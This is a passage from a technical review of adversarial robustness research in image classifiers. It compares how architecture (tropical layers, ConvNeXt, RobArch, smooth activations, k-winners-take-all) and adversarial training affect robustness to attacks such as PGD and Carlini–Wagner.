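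The MNIST results also give some support to the prediction about other norms. The networks were trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, and their errors under ℓ∞ PGD were within one percentage point of each other. Under ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 2.8, the errors were 12.4% for the tropical network, 15.3% for the ordinary one and 28.1% for maxout. That budget lets an attacker change a few pixels by far more than the 0.1 that the ℓ∞ budget allows, so training had not covered all of this region, and the final layer still made a difference there. On CIFAR-10, however, the three networks were almost equally robust in every norm tested. Either the prediction is wrong for larger networks or the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks did not go far enough beyond the trained region.

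Even if adversarial training makes the tropical layer redundant, the layer may still be useful to someone who lacks the computing resources for adversarial training. Standard training of the tropical ResNet-50 took 2,409 seconds, about the same as for the ordinary network. Adversarial training of the ordinary network took 54,855 seconds with twice as many graphics processors. ℓ∞ PGD attacks succeeded 59.8% of the time against the tropical network with standard training, compared with 48.6% against the adversarially trained ordinary network. The tropical layer therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap in robustness between standard and adversarial training of the ordinary network. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025), a follow-up, also describes the tropical network as naturally robust "without adversarial training".

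### An attack that still favours the tropical layer

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack does not fit the pattern. It searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and Pasque and colleagues set no limit on its size. The table below gives test errors instead of success rates, which are hard to calculate because this attack seems to have corrected some of the networks' original mistakes. The number in brackets is the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations found on CIFAR-10.

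| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer, CIFAR-10 | 85.5% (0.55) | 85.3% (1.15) |
| Tropical layer, CIFAR-10 | 60.1% (0.87) | 66.4% (1.04) |
| Ordinary layer, MNIST | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Tropical layer, MNIST | 6.0% | 22.4% |
| Ordinary layer, SVHN | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| Tropical layer, SVHN | 42.2% | 93.8% |

The tropical layer kept most of its advantage after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but lost nearly all of it on SVHN. Pasque and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes tropical networks "less robust against adversarial attacks", but this is true only of the CW attack, which succeeded more often on the adversarially trained network, though it needed larger perturbations. In every other comparison they report, adversarial training made the tropical network harder to fool.

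The CW results are poor evidence that the layer keeps the decision boundary far from the images. If the size of a perturbation is unlimited, a successful one always exists, because the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. Each time the attack failed, its search therefore missed a perturbation that would have worked.

Pasque and colleagues suggest why the search might fail. Take class points at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0) and an image with features (−3, 5, 0). Its tropical distances to the two points are 8 and 8.5. Both distances are calculated from the first and second features, so a small change to either feature changes both distances equally and the gap stays at 0.5. The boundary is where the first feature equals 0.5, but the gradient of the gap is zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to move to reach the boundary. PGD should be less prone to this problem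 because its loss combines the scores of all ten classes, and some of those distances will usually depend on other features.

The failures also distort the average perturbation sizes, which leave out the images on which the attack found nothing. The tropical network had many such images, so its averages cover a different set of images from the ordinary network's. With the tropical layer, the average rose from 0.55 to 0.87 under standard training and fell from 1.15 to 1.04 under adversarial training.

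### Whether straightening is the cause

Pasque and colleagues rely on the 2018 work of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to explain that straightening cancelled the layer's effect. This explanation is a hypothesis, because they did not measure the curvature of their own networks' boundaries. They name the geometry of adversarially trained tropical networks as a subject for further work.

Another possible explanation is that the three CIFAR-10 networks reached a shared ceiling on robustness. They had the same layers below the final one, the same data and the same training method, and any of these could have set a ceiling whether or not the networks' boundaries had the same shape. The tropical layer might also help by limiting slope, which has little to do with corners. Each tropical distance depends on only two features at a time, with a slope of exactly 1 or −1, whereas the weights of an ordinary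 layer can grow and make its scores steeper. Adversarial training also encourages a limit on slope, so the two methods could overlap there. The limit is not firm, though, because the layers below can still amplify the features.

Measuring the slope and curvature of all four networks would help distinguish these explanations. If straightening is the cause, the tropical network's boundary in pixel space should have a distinctive shape after standard training but not after adversarial training. If the two methods overlap because both affect the slope, the boundary's shape might hardly differ between the ordinary and tropical networks after either kind of training.

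Pasque and colleagues appear to be alone in blaming straightening for the loss of an architectural gain. *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (2021) argues that the "excessive flatness" adversarial training causes can be exploited by decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the predicted class and has to find the boundary by trial and error. The most useful thing such an attacker can learn is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. An estimate of that direction stays accurate over a wide area if the boundary is flat, but soon goes out of date if it is strongly curved. The paper compares kinds of attack, not architectures, but the same mechanism could undo an architectural gain. An architecture that hinders attackers by making the boundary hard to follow would lose that benefit once the boundary was flat, even if the distance to it stayed the same.

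### Measuring the boundary in two architectures

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary directly, in two architectures with both kinds of training. They used the shape operator, a tool from differential geometry. Every point on a smooth surface has a unit vector perpendicular to the surface, and the shape operator gives the rate at which that vector turns as the point moves along the surface in any direction. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input dimensions and the boundary has one fewer, so there are 3,071 principal curvatures at each point.

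Let F = f_i − f_j be the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong one, so that the boundary is where F = 0. If H is the table of second derivatives of F and u is a unit vector along the boundary, the curvature in that direction is

−uᵀHu / ‖∇F‖

The formula gives the correct curvature for a circle. For F = r² − x₁² − x₂², the second derivative in the tangent direction is −2 and the gradient has length 2r, so the curvature is 2/(2r) = 1/r. Doubling F doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the curvature stays the same. Less extreme scores therefore can't make the boundary look straighter, as they could in the 2018 measurements of the loss.

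The formula needs second derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at its corners, so Paiton and colleagues used networks with ELU, a smooth activation function. They report that using ELU hardly affected clean or adversarial accuracy. The tropical layer also has corners, so anyone applying the method to it would first have to replace its maxima and minima with smooth approximations.

The main experiments used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that both the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified correctly. The adversarially trained network withstood much larger perturbations. Perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.25 were estimated to reduce the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.3% to 1.9%, and the adversarially trained network's from 90.8% to 79.9%. At 0.5, the size used in training, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 65.4% for the adversarially trained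 one. At 2, even the adversarially trained network was only 2.7% accurate.

The curvature measurements used 50 of the images and, for each, up to ten of the directions in which the boundary was closest. Adversarial training flattened the boundary near the images and, to a lesser extent, midway between pairs of test images. At every point measured, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others.

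They also restricted the shape operator to small groups of directions. The restricted operator is P s Pᵀ, where s is the original operator and the rows of the matrix P are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the chosen directions. Curvature was much greater among the directions in which the boundary was closest than among random directions, and the difference between the two kinds of training was also clearer there. Sampling curvature only in random directions would therefore miss much of what adversarial training does.

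An appendix adds a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, and compares it with the ResNet-50 after both standard and adversarial training. After standard training, the two networks had similar distances to the boundary. After adversarial training, the WideResNet's boundary was farther away than the ResNet-50's. Both differences were small compared with the difference between standard and adversarial training. The WideResNet's curvature, measured on ten images and eight directions, looked similar to the ResNet-50's. Paiton and colleagues conclude that training affects distance and curvature much more than architecture does.

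That conclusion is consistent with the idea that adversarial training largely controls the boundary, but it gives less support to the idea that adversarial training removes the differences between architectures. These two networks were alike after standard training and differed after adversarial training, which is the opposite of what cancellation would produce. The architecture may not be the cause, however, because the two adversarially trained networks came from different research groups that used different training settings. Paiton and colleagues think the settings mattered more than the architecture. They also used only one training run for each CIFAR-10 network, although they found little variation among five runs on MNIST.

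The choice of architectures is a more basic limit. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 belong to the same family, and neither was designed for robustness, unlike the sparse coding networks that Paiton studied in 2020. How much architecture appears to matter depends on how different the architectures are, and the experiment compares the largest known change in training with a change in size and width. The architectures also had no robustness advantage under standard training, so adversarial training had none to cancel. Repeating the measurements on the tropical network would be a much stronger test.

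Networks with similar average distances to the boundary can also have different boundaries. For example, two networks could both have a boundary 0.1 away from a typical image but in unrelated directions. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) tests for such differences by measuring how well adversarial examples made for one network fool another. Across 69 architectures, it finds that changing the architecture made networks less alike than changing the random starting weights or settings such as the learning rate. Architecture therefore seems to influence where the boundary lies, even when the average distance is about the same. The class counts of Paiton and colleagues may show a similar effect after adversarial training. Around images of cats, the mix of nearby wrong classes became more even in the ResNet-50 but less even in the WideResNet, although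 with ten images per class this could be chance.

### How alike adversarially trained networks become

If adversarial training overrides the architecture, the resulting networks should also resemble each other internally. In 2022 Jones and colleagues proposed the "modified universality hypothesis", which holds that robust networks trained for the same task learn similar representations whatever their architecture or random starting weights. A representation is the list of values that an image produces in one of the network's layers.

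Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, tested whether two networks ignore the same changes to an image. They started with random pixels and adjusted them until the first network's representation almost matched its representation of a real image, though the result might still look like noise to a person. They then gave the real and constructed images to the second network and measured how similar its two sets of representations were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

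Two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, with different starting weights, scored 0.61 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. Two adversarially trained ResNet-18s scored 0.93 and 0.94. Directly comparing their representations of ordinary images would not have shown this difference, because both pairs scored above 0.93 on that comparison. Nanda and colleagues then compared ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG16 and VGG19. VGG networks lack the shortcut connections that define a ResNet, which makes this a bigger architectural change than the one Paiton and colleagues studied. Adversarially trained networks scored highly even across the two families.

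The similarity between adversarially trained networks holds for typical inputs but nearly vanishes in the worst case, which is what matters for robustness to attack. When Nanda and colleagues chose the altered images to change the second network's representation as much as possible, the scores of the adversarially trained pair fell to 0.10 and 0.08, hardly better than those of the ordinary pair.

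They also compared three forms of adversarial training on a single architecture, ResNet-18: the standard method and two variants with different loss functions, TRADES and MART. The three networks had similar clean and robust accuracy, but the scores for how much they shared were only moderate, around 0.5 in most comparisons. TRADES and the standard method matched most closely. This supports the claim that training matters more than architecture, since changing the loss had more effect than changing the family of network. But it also means that adversarial training does not impose a single solution on every network. Networks with equal robust accuracy can have quite different internal workings, so the matching scores of the ordinary and tropical networks do not establish that their boundaries match.

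Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, report that adversarial training makes networks' representations converge across learning methods. These methods include contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognize altered copies of the same image without labels. In each case, adversarial training made a network's representations of clean and attacked images much more alike. They did not vary the architecture, so their results bear only on the general strength of adversarial training.

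Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, replied to Jones and colleagues by checking whether robust networks also make the same predictions. They compared networks of several architectures on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The networks in each comparison had trained on the same data with the same ℓ2 budget. On ordinary images, the networks agreed less often as the budget rose, although they should agree more often if robust networks converge.

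Lower accuracy could explain part of this disagreement, because networks trained with larger budgets make more mistakes on unaltered images and so have more chances to differ. But two networks that are each right 60% of the time could still give the same answer to every image. Klabunde and colleagues calculated the highest agreement that the networks' accuracies would allow and found that the most robust networks agreed far less than that.

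Four measures of similarity between networks' representations all rose with robustness on the full ImageNet, as Jones and colleagues had found. On the smaller ImageNet and CIFAR-10, only one of the four was significantly related to robustness. But when Klabunde and colleagues used images constructed much like those of Nanda and colleagues, the networks became more alike on all three datasets. Adversarially trained networks thus seem to rely on increasingly similar features of an image but make different predictions from them.

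Klabunde and colleagues traced most of this disagreement to the final classification layer. On the full ImageNet, by most of their measures, two networks' representations were even more similar for images they classified differently than for images they classified the same way. Retraining only the final layers brought the networks' predictions closer together.

This rules out the claim that adversarial training gives every architecture the same boundary, but it does not refute the weaker view that adversarial training overrides the architecture. Two networks can disagree about many images and still keep their boundaries equally far from the images they classify correctly, and only that distance matters for robust accuracy. The final layer is also the part that Pasque and colleagues replaced, so their ordinary and tropical networks may have reached almost the same robust accuracy by resisting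 attacks on different images. Comparing the two networks image by image would show whether this happened, which their published totals cannot. If both networks fail on the same images, at similar distances, the tropical layer has probably become redundant. Failures on different images would mean that the layer still affects the boundary after adversarial training, and that its gains on some images offset its losses on others.

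## The view that architecture still matters under adversarial training

The argument that adversarial training overrides the architecture assumes that training produces the decision boundary its objective specifies, but real networks fall well short of that. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifies 63.87% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, but only 34.96% under AutoAttack at 4/255 in ℓ∞, so the attack succeeds on about 45% of the images the network had classified correctly. Redesigning the network while keeping its size and training method the same raised robust accuracy to 44.14%. This gain of 9.18 points is far larger than the 0.41 points that the tropical layer added to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

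A gain like this may arise because some architectures respond better to adversarial training, either because the training attack works better on them or because what they learn carries over better to new images. Such a gain could appear only with adversarial training, and it need not come from the boundary shape that an architecture tends to produce under standard training.

### Smooth activation functions

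The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero. The training attack computes a gradient at one point and then moves the image. If many ReLUs switch on or off along the way, that gradient is a poor guide to where the loss is highest, so the attack finds weaker adversarial examples and the network learns less from them. The slope of a smooth replacement changes gradually. The slope of the SiLU, for example, which multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e^−x), rises only from about 0.45 to 0.55 between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. Smoothness should also improve the gradients that update the weights.

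Xie, Tan and colleagues argued for this view in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020). Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 33.0% to 42.3%.

Peng and colleagues later found smaller gains when they trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with Fast-AT, a quick form of adversarial training that uses a single-step attack. Against ten-step PGD at 4/255, robust accuracy was 30.59% with the ReLU, 33.12% with the GELU (another smooth function) and 34.07% with the SiLU.

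Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, often found no gain from replacing the ReLU with a smooth activation function. They used perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet, and tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each activation function. With a basic recipe of 100 epochs, the ReLU beat the smooth functions in most combinations of dataset and network size. With a recipe of 400 epochs that also averaged the weights over time, the SiLU, a smooth function, beat it on CIFAR-10. The smooth functions did well only when the weight decay excluded the batch normalization parameters. Peng and colleagues regard excluding them as the correct implementation, which narrows the disagreement.

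Smooth activations therefore help in many settings, but how much they help depends on the rest of the recipe, and 9.3 points is at the high end. Even a three-point gain counts against the idea that straightening the loss makes such changes redundant. Adversarial training already makes the loss much straighter near the data, yet a smoother activation function still improved robustness on ImageNet.

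### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, changed a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T step by step. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design features from vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and process them as a sequence. At each step, they trained the new network on ImageNet in the standard way, then trained it adversarially for 16 epochs with a single-step ℓ∞ attack of size 4/255. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images with two PGD-type attacks from AutoAttack.

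Three of the changes matter most. The first is a "patchify" stem, a first layer that processes the image in separate squares instead of sliding an overlapping window across it. The second is depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel of the image's representation separately; Croce and Hein widened the layers to keep the number of parameters roughly constant. The third replaces the ReLU with the GELU. The ℓ2 column shows robustness to perturbations of length 2, which were not used in training.

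| Architecture | ℓ∞ at 4/255 | ℓ2 at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| GELU only | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| Patchify stem only | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| Patchify stem and GELU | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Patchify stem, GELU and depth-wise convolutions | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | 29.5% |

The full sequence of changes raises ℓ∞ accuracy by 9.8 points. Each accuracy was measured on 1,000 images and has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller steps are unreliable, but the total gain is well beyond what chance would explain. The effects of the changes are also not additive. The patchify stem alone lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 0.7 points and the GELU alone raised it by 1.5, but together they raised it by 5.3, so testing the stem alone would have missed its benefit.

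Under standard training, the networks along this path had similar clean accuracy, between 70.9% and 73.9%. After adversarial training, their robust accuracy varied by ten points, a spread one could not have predicted from those figures.

The gain also persisted with longer training. After 100 epochs against a stronger training attack, a ResNet-50 reached 36.7% robust accuracy and ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2%. This ResNet-50 already used GELU, so the activation function can't explain the difference. The gap in clean accuracy is also too small to explain it, at 68.9% for the ResNet-50 and 70.7% for ConvNeXt-T. In testing, the attack succeeded on about 47% of the images that the ResNet-50 had classified correctly and about 35% of those that ConvNeXt-T had. A ResNet-50 with just the three changes reached 44.0%, although its training attack took up to three steps, compared with at most two for the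 other networks.

Croce and Hein tested two networks whose results closely fit the prediction that architectural differences should survive mainly for perturbations that training did not cover. A small vision transformer, DeiT-S, and a ResNet-50 from the same earlier study had nearly equal robust accuracy in ℓ∞, the norm used in training, at 35.6% and 36.7%. The transformer did much better in two norms not used in training, with 40.1% against 15.6% in ℓ2 and 21.7% against 3.1% in ℓ1.

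ConvNeXt-T does not fit the prediction, because its advantage over the ResNet-50 appears at the exact norm and budget used to train both networks. The prediction therefore holds for only some pairs of architectures.

Croce and Hein conjecture that the patchify stem has a large effect on ℓ2 robustness because it reads the image in separate squares, which works somewhat like reducing the input's number of dimensions, d. A perturbation's ℓ2 length lies between its ℓ∞ size and √d times that size, so a smaller d brings the two norms closer together, and training against one would also protect against the other. They did not test this directly.

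### Depth, width and the last stage

A bigger network is usually more robust after adversarial training, so a fair comparison of designs has to hold size fixed. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from WideResNet-34-10, a common CIFAR-10 network made of three stages with five blocks of layers each. They set the number of blocks in each stage independently to 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, which gave 125 networks, and trained each one with ten-step PGD at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under twenty-step PGD at the same limit still differed by about six points.

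The standard network came 45th out of the 125. The best had nine blocks in its first stage, seven in its second and one in its last, with about half the standard network's parameters. Picking the best of 125 networks by test score exaggerates its lead, but the top five all had a last stage of only one or three blocks. Narrowing the last stage instead of shortening it worked about as well. A narrowed network with 17 million parameters reached roughly 54%, the same as the best of the 125.

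To explain this, Huang and colleagues turned to the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch a change in its input. For a network with random Gaussian weights, they derive the upper bound

L ≤ product over layers j of (√h_{j−1} + √h_j) · σ_j

where h_j is the width of layer j and σ_j is the spread of its weights. With σ = 0.1, a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs contributes a factor of 2, and one with 400 of each contributes 4. Wider and deeper networks could therefore amplify a perturbation more. They argue that adversarial training needs capacity but pays for it in stretching, and that the last stage is where capacity is worth least.

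The bound supports that argument only weakly, because trained weights are not random and the usual starting weights have a spread that shrinks as 1/√h, which makes a layer's factor independent of its width h. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

Two other groups reached compatible conclusions. On CIFAR-10, a 2022 study by Huang and colleagues also found that the best networks had a small last stage, and that deep, narrow networks beat shallow, wide ones that used the same amount of computation. Robustness peaked when depth made up about 70% of the total of depth and width, as the study measured them, and fell quickly above that.

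On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues divided the width of each stage by its depth and averaged the results over all stages but the last. A ResNet-50 has widths of 64, 128 and 256 and depths of 3, 4 and 6 in those stages, so its average is 32. The most robust networks had averages between 7.5 and 13.5. Moving a ResNet-50 into that range, with almost no change in the number of parameters, raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 by 3.28 points.

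### Block design and squeeze-and-excitation

The 2022 study also redesigned the network's blocks and trained with TRADES. In a very large network, the redesign raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD at 8/255 from 56.78% to 60.48%, while keeping size (267 to 270 million parameters) and computation about the same. More than half of the 3.70-point gain came from splitting each convolution into smaller ones, each feeding the next. Repeated runs differed by only a few tenths of a point.

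The final networks, called RobustResNets, combine the new blocks with the rule for depth and width. The smallest reached 54.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.66% for a WideResNet that used the same amount of computation and nearly twice as many parameters.

On ImageNet, *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested components one at a time in more than 150 networks, most of them held near the 26 million parameters of a ResNet-50. The size limit matters because enlarging the convolution windows from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 raised accuracy under PGD by 4.24 points but also tripled the number of parameters. RobArch-S, a design that combined the helpful changes, raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 from 30.43% to 39.88% when trained with Fast-AT. *Robust Principles*, from the same group, reports final ImageNet networks with the same clean and AutoAttack accuracies as RobArch's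 at all three sizes, so the two papers count as one result on that dataset.

Independent groups have reported some of the same findings. *RobArch* and Croce and Hein both found that robustness fell with blocks that widen in the middle instead of narrowing, and with fewer activation functions in a block. ConvNeXt has both features, yet it was more robust.

The groups disagree about squeeze-and-excitation, an add-on that rescales a network's channels depending on the image. It averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through a small two-layer network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting weight. The width of the small network's middle layer is the number of channels divided by the reduction ratio r, so with 256 channels and r = 16, it has 16 values.

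On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that adding a squeeze-and-excitation block in the usual way reduced robustness, although it normally improves accuracy under standard training. They suspected that the block suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly. When they added a connection that carries the unweighted channels past it, the block improved robustness instead, contributing 1.00 of the 3.70 points above. On ImageNet, *RobArch* found that the usual version, with a reduction ratio of 4, raised robust accuracy by about two points.

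Peng and colleagues blame the reduction ratio, r, when squeeze-and-excitation lowers robustness. They trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with six values of r and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The network without squeeze-and-excitation scored 48.38%. Adding it changed accuracy by +0.75 points at r = 4, +0.51 at r = 16, −0.18 at r = 32 and −0.94 at r = 64.

They say Huang and colleagues used r = 16, but their own six-value comparison shows a small gain at that value. The explanation would work better for r = 64, the value in the final RobustResNet block. Otherwise, something else must differ, possibly the training loss. Huang and colleagues used TRADES by default, while the six-value comparison appears to have used standard adversarial training. The dataset is probably not the cause, because the usual version of squeeze-and-excitation could help or hurt on CIFAR-10 alone.

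### How far the gains depend on the training method

If architecture matters in its own right, a better design should remain better under different forms of adversarial training. *RobArch* includes a small test of this, in which Peng and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, RobArch-S and one intermediate design with both Fast-AT and standard adversarial training. The three ranked in the same order under both methods. Moving from the ResNet-50 to the intermediate design raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 by 6.18 points with Fast-AT and 6.01 with standard adversarial training, and moving from there to RobArch-S added another 3.27 and 2.52 points. These gains are similar, but the three networks are closely related, and the group had used Fast-AT to choose the designs.

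The ranking of less closely related architectures can reverse between studies. With Fast-AT, Peng and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 30.43% for a ResNet-50 and 10.51% for ConvNeXt-T, while Croce and Hein found the opposite ranking. ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy was 21.35%, so it had barely learned the task. Peng and colleagues attributed this to their optimizer, learning rate and data augmentation, which differ from those normally used for transformer-like networks. Croce and Hein used an optimizer common for such networks and started from weights produced by standard training. A ranking under one recipe may therefore reflect which architecture the recipe suits.

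Single-step training adds the risk of catastrophic overfitting, which can make a design look worse than it would after multi-step training. In *RobArch*, shrinking the window of a ResNet-50's first layer from 7 × 7 to 5 × 5 or 3 × 3 left the network with no robustness, and making networks too deep had the same effect.

Peng and colleagues also applied their design rules to WideResNets and trained them on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and its variants TRADES and MART. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 before and after the redesign. For the last two rows, they added images from a generative model to the training data.

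| Training method | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.45% → 51.96% | 50.19% → 52.13% |
| TRADES | 51.79% → 52.10% | – |
| MART | 50.30% → 50.81% | – |
| With 1 million generated images | 61.66% → 65.11% | 65.02% → 66.33% |
| With 50 million generated images | – | 70.69% → 71.07% |

The redesign improved robustness every time, by 0.31 to 3.51 points. In the larger network, the gain shrank from 1.94 to 1.31 to 0.38 points as the training data grew, which is what a shared ceiling on robustness would produce. But the smaller network gained as much with a million generated images as without them. The 0.38-point gain amounts to 38 of the 10,000 test images and could be chance, since repeated runs in the 2022 study by Huang and colleagues had standard deviations of up to 0.29 points.

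The RobustResNets' advantage similarly varied with the loss function used in training. Under twenty-step PGD, the smallest RobustResNet beat the comparable WideResNet by 5.2 points with standard adversarial training, 2.8 with TRADES and 1.7 with MART. The WideResNet's accuracy rose in the same order, from 52.44% to 55.90% to 57.69%. Better training thus provided some of the robustness that the better architecture would otherwise have added. This is a partial version of the cancellation that Pasque and colleagues saw, but it appears when moving from weaker to stronger forms of adversarial training.

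On CIFAR-10, training also has a larger effect than architecture. Adding 50 million generated images raised the robust accuracy of the unmodified WideResNet-70-16 by 20.5 points, while no redesign in the table added more than 3.51. The redesigned version had the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2023, at 71.07%, but nearly all of its lead over older networks came from the added images.

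Architecture matters more on ImageNet, where standard adversarial training left more room for improvement. RobArch-L took first place on the ImageNet leaderboard in January 2023 with 48.94% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The previous leader, XCiT-L12, is a transformer that also uses convolutions. It reached 47.60% with the same number of parameters. Another transformer, Swin-B, reached 38.61% with 88 million parameters. Other groups trained the transformers with their own recipes, so small differences between them and RobArch mean little. But both convolutional networks and transformers have produced good and bad results, and the details of the design seem to matter more than the family.

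### The missing comparison with standard training

Nearly all of these studies compare adversarially trained networks with each other. They establish that architecture affects robustness after adversarial training, often by several points. They don't show whether an advantage under standard training carries over, because they don't include standard-trained versions of the same architectures.

Adding the missing results for standard training at the usual perturbation budgets would not help much, because ordinary networks tend to score close to zero there. If a ResNet-50 and RobArch-S both scored zero after standard training, the interaction would be about +9 points, the opposite of cancellation, even if RobArch-S kept the decision boundary twice as far from the images. Detecting any advantage the design has without adversarial training would require smaller budgets or measurements of minimal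 perturbations.

Croce and Hein made one comparison that includes both kinds of training. It uses an attack that can change the pixels in a single 16 × 16 square of an ImageNet image by any amount. The adversarially trained networks had been trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 images.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 14.5% |
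| DeiT-S | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| XCiT-S | 4.1% | 18.7% |

DeiT-S ranked last after standard training and first after adversarial training. It scored 1.2 points below the ResNet-50 after standard training and 6.9 points above it after adversarial training, an interaction of +8.1 points. However, the scores after standard training span only 41 images in 1,000, too close to zero for their ranking to mean much. The safest reading is that adversarial training revealed or created a difference between these architectures rather than removing one.

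The evidence on ordinary ℓ∞ attacks goes against this view. Croce and Hein cite a 2021 study by Shao and colleagues, which suggests that vision transformers with standard training resist such attacks better than ResNets do. They also cite Bai and colleagues, who reported in the same year that the difference may disappear after adversarial training. Bai and colleagues also found that it may disappear without adversarial training, once both architectures have similar standard training recipes. If so, the transformers' advantage came from their training, and there was no architectural gain for adversarial training to cancel, unlike with the tropical layer.

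## The view that the lost robustness was never real

An architecture can look robust after standard training because attacks on it fail, even though its decision boundary is no farther from the images than an ordinary network's. If adversarial training then smooths the loss, the attacks start to work and the apparent gain disappears. On this view, the tropical network of Pasque and colleagues had no extra robustness for adversarial training to remove.

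Suppose the best possible attack leaves both an ordinary and a redesigned network with 5% robust accuracy after standard training and 45% after adversarial training. PGD matches the best attack on three of these four networks. On the redesigned network with standard training, it misses many adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy is 25%. The redesign seems to add 20 points without adversarial training and nothing with it. The measured interaction is −20 points, although the redesign did not make the network more robust. A real gain that adversarial training made redundant could produce the same figures, so distinguishing the two explanations requires more than one attack.

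### How a discontinuous activation misleads an attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a network's design can cause gradient masking. An operation with no usable derivative can leave the gradients missing or wrong, randomness in the network can make them random, and very deep computation can make them vanish or explode. Seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference relied on such effects, and new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the other two, and Athalye and colleagues believe that it does not mask gradients.

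In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) deliberately broke their network's gradients so that its adversarial examples would be "evasive rather than eliminated". Their only architectural change was to replace the ReLU with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), an activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer's output and sets the rest to zero. The number k is a fixed share of the layer's size, so at a share of 0.1 a layer with 1,000 values keeps 100.

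A layer with two values, 3.00 and 2.98, shows the effect. With k = 1, only the larger value survives. Suppose the correct class's lead over its rival is 10 minus the first value if the first survives, and 10 minus five times the second value if the second survives. The lead is then 10 − 3 = 7, and the prediction changes when it falls below zero. An attacker following the gradient would raise the first value, and would have to raise it by more than 7. But there is a much closer adversarial example in the opposite direction. Lowering the first value by just over 0.02 makes the second value the larger one, and the lead drops to 10 − 5 × 2.98 = −4.9.

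Xiao and colleagues prove that in a single layer with random weights, the wider the layer, the smaller the input change needed to alter which values survive. In a deep network, such a switch changes the inputs to the next layer, which can cause more switches there. The network can still learn because the loss changes fairly smoothly as the weights change.

### An attack adapted to k-winners-take-all

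Xiao and colleagues reported that k-WTA networks withstood white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights, better than ReLU networks in every test, both with and without adversarial training. They also tested with adversarial examples made for a separately trained network, a method that *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls weak.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested k-WTA and twelve other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, using adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. The attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below what had been claimed. Nearly all the original papers had already used some form of adaptive attack, so using one does not guarantee a good test.

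They first ran PGD against k-WTA for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then plotted the class scores along a random direction, changing the input by at most 0.1%. The correct class's lead alternated between roughly constant stretches and jumps to new levels. A gradient computed within one stretch therefore can't be used to predict the lead after the next jump.

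They solved this by averaging the gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps and leaves the overall slope. They ran this attack for 100 steps on the ResNet-18s that Xiao and colleagues had released. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

| | Original claim | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-WTA, standard training | 13.1% | 0% |
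| k-WTA, adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

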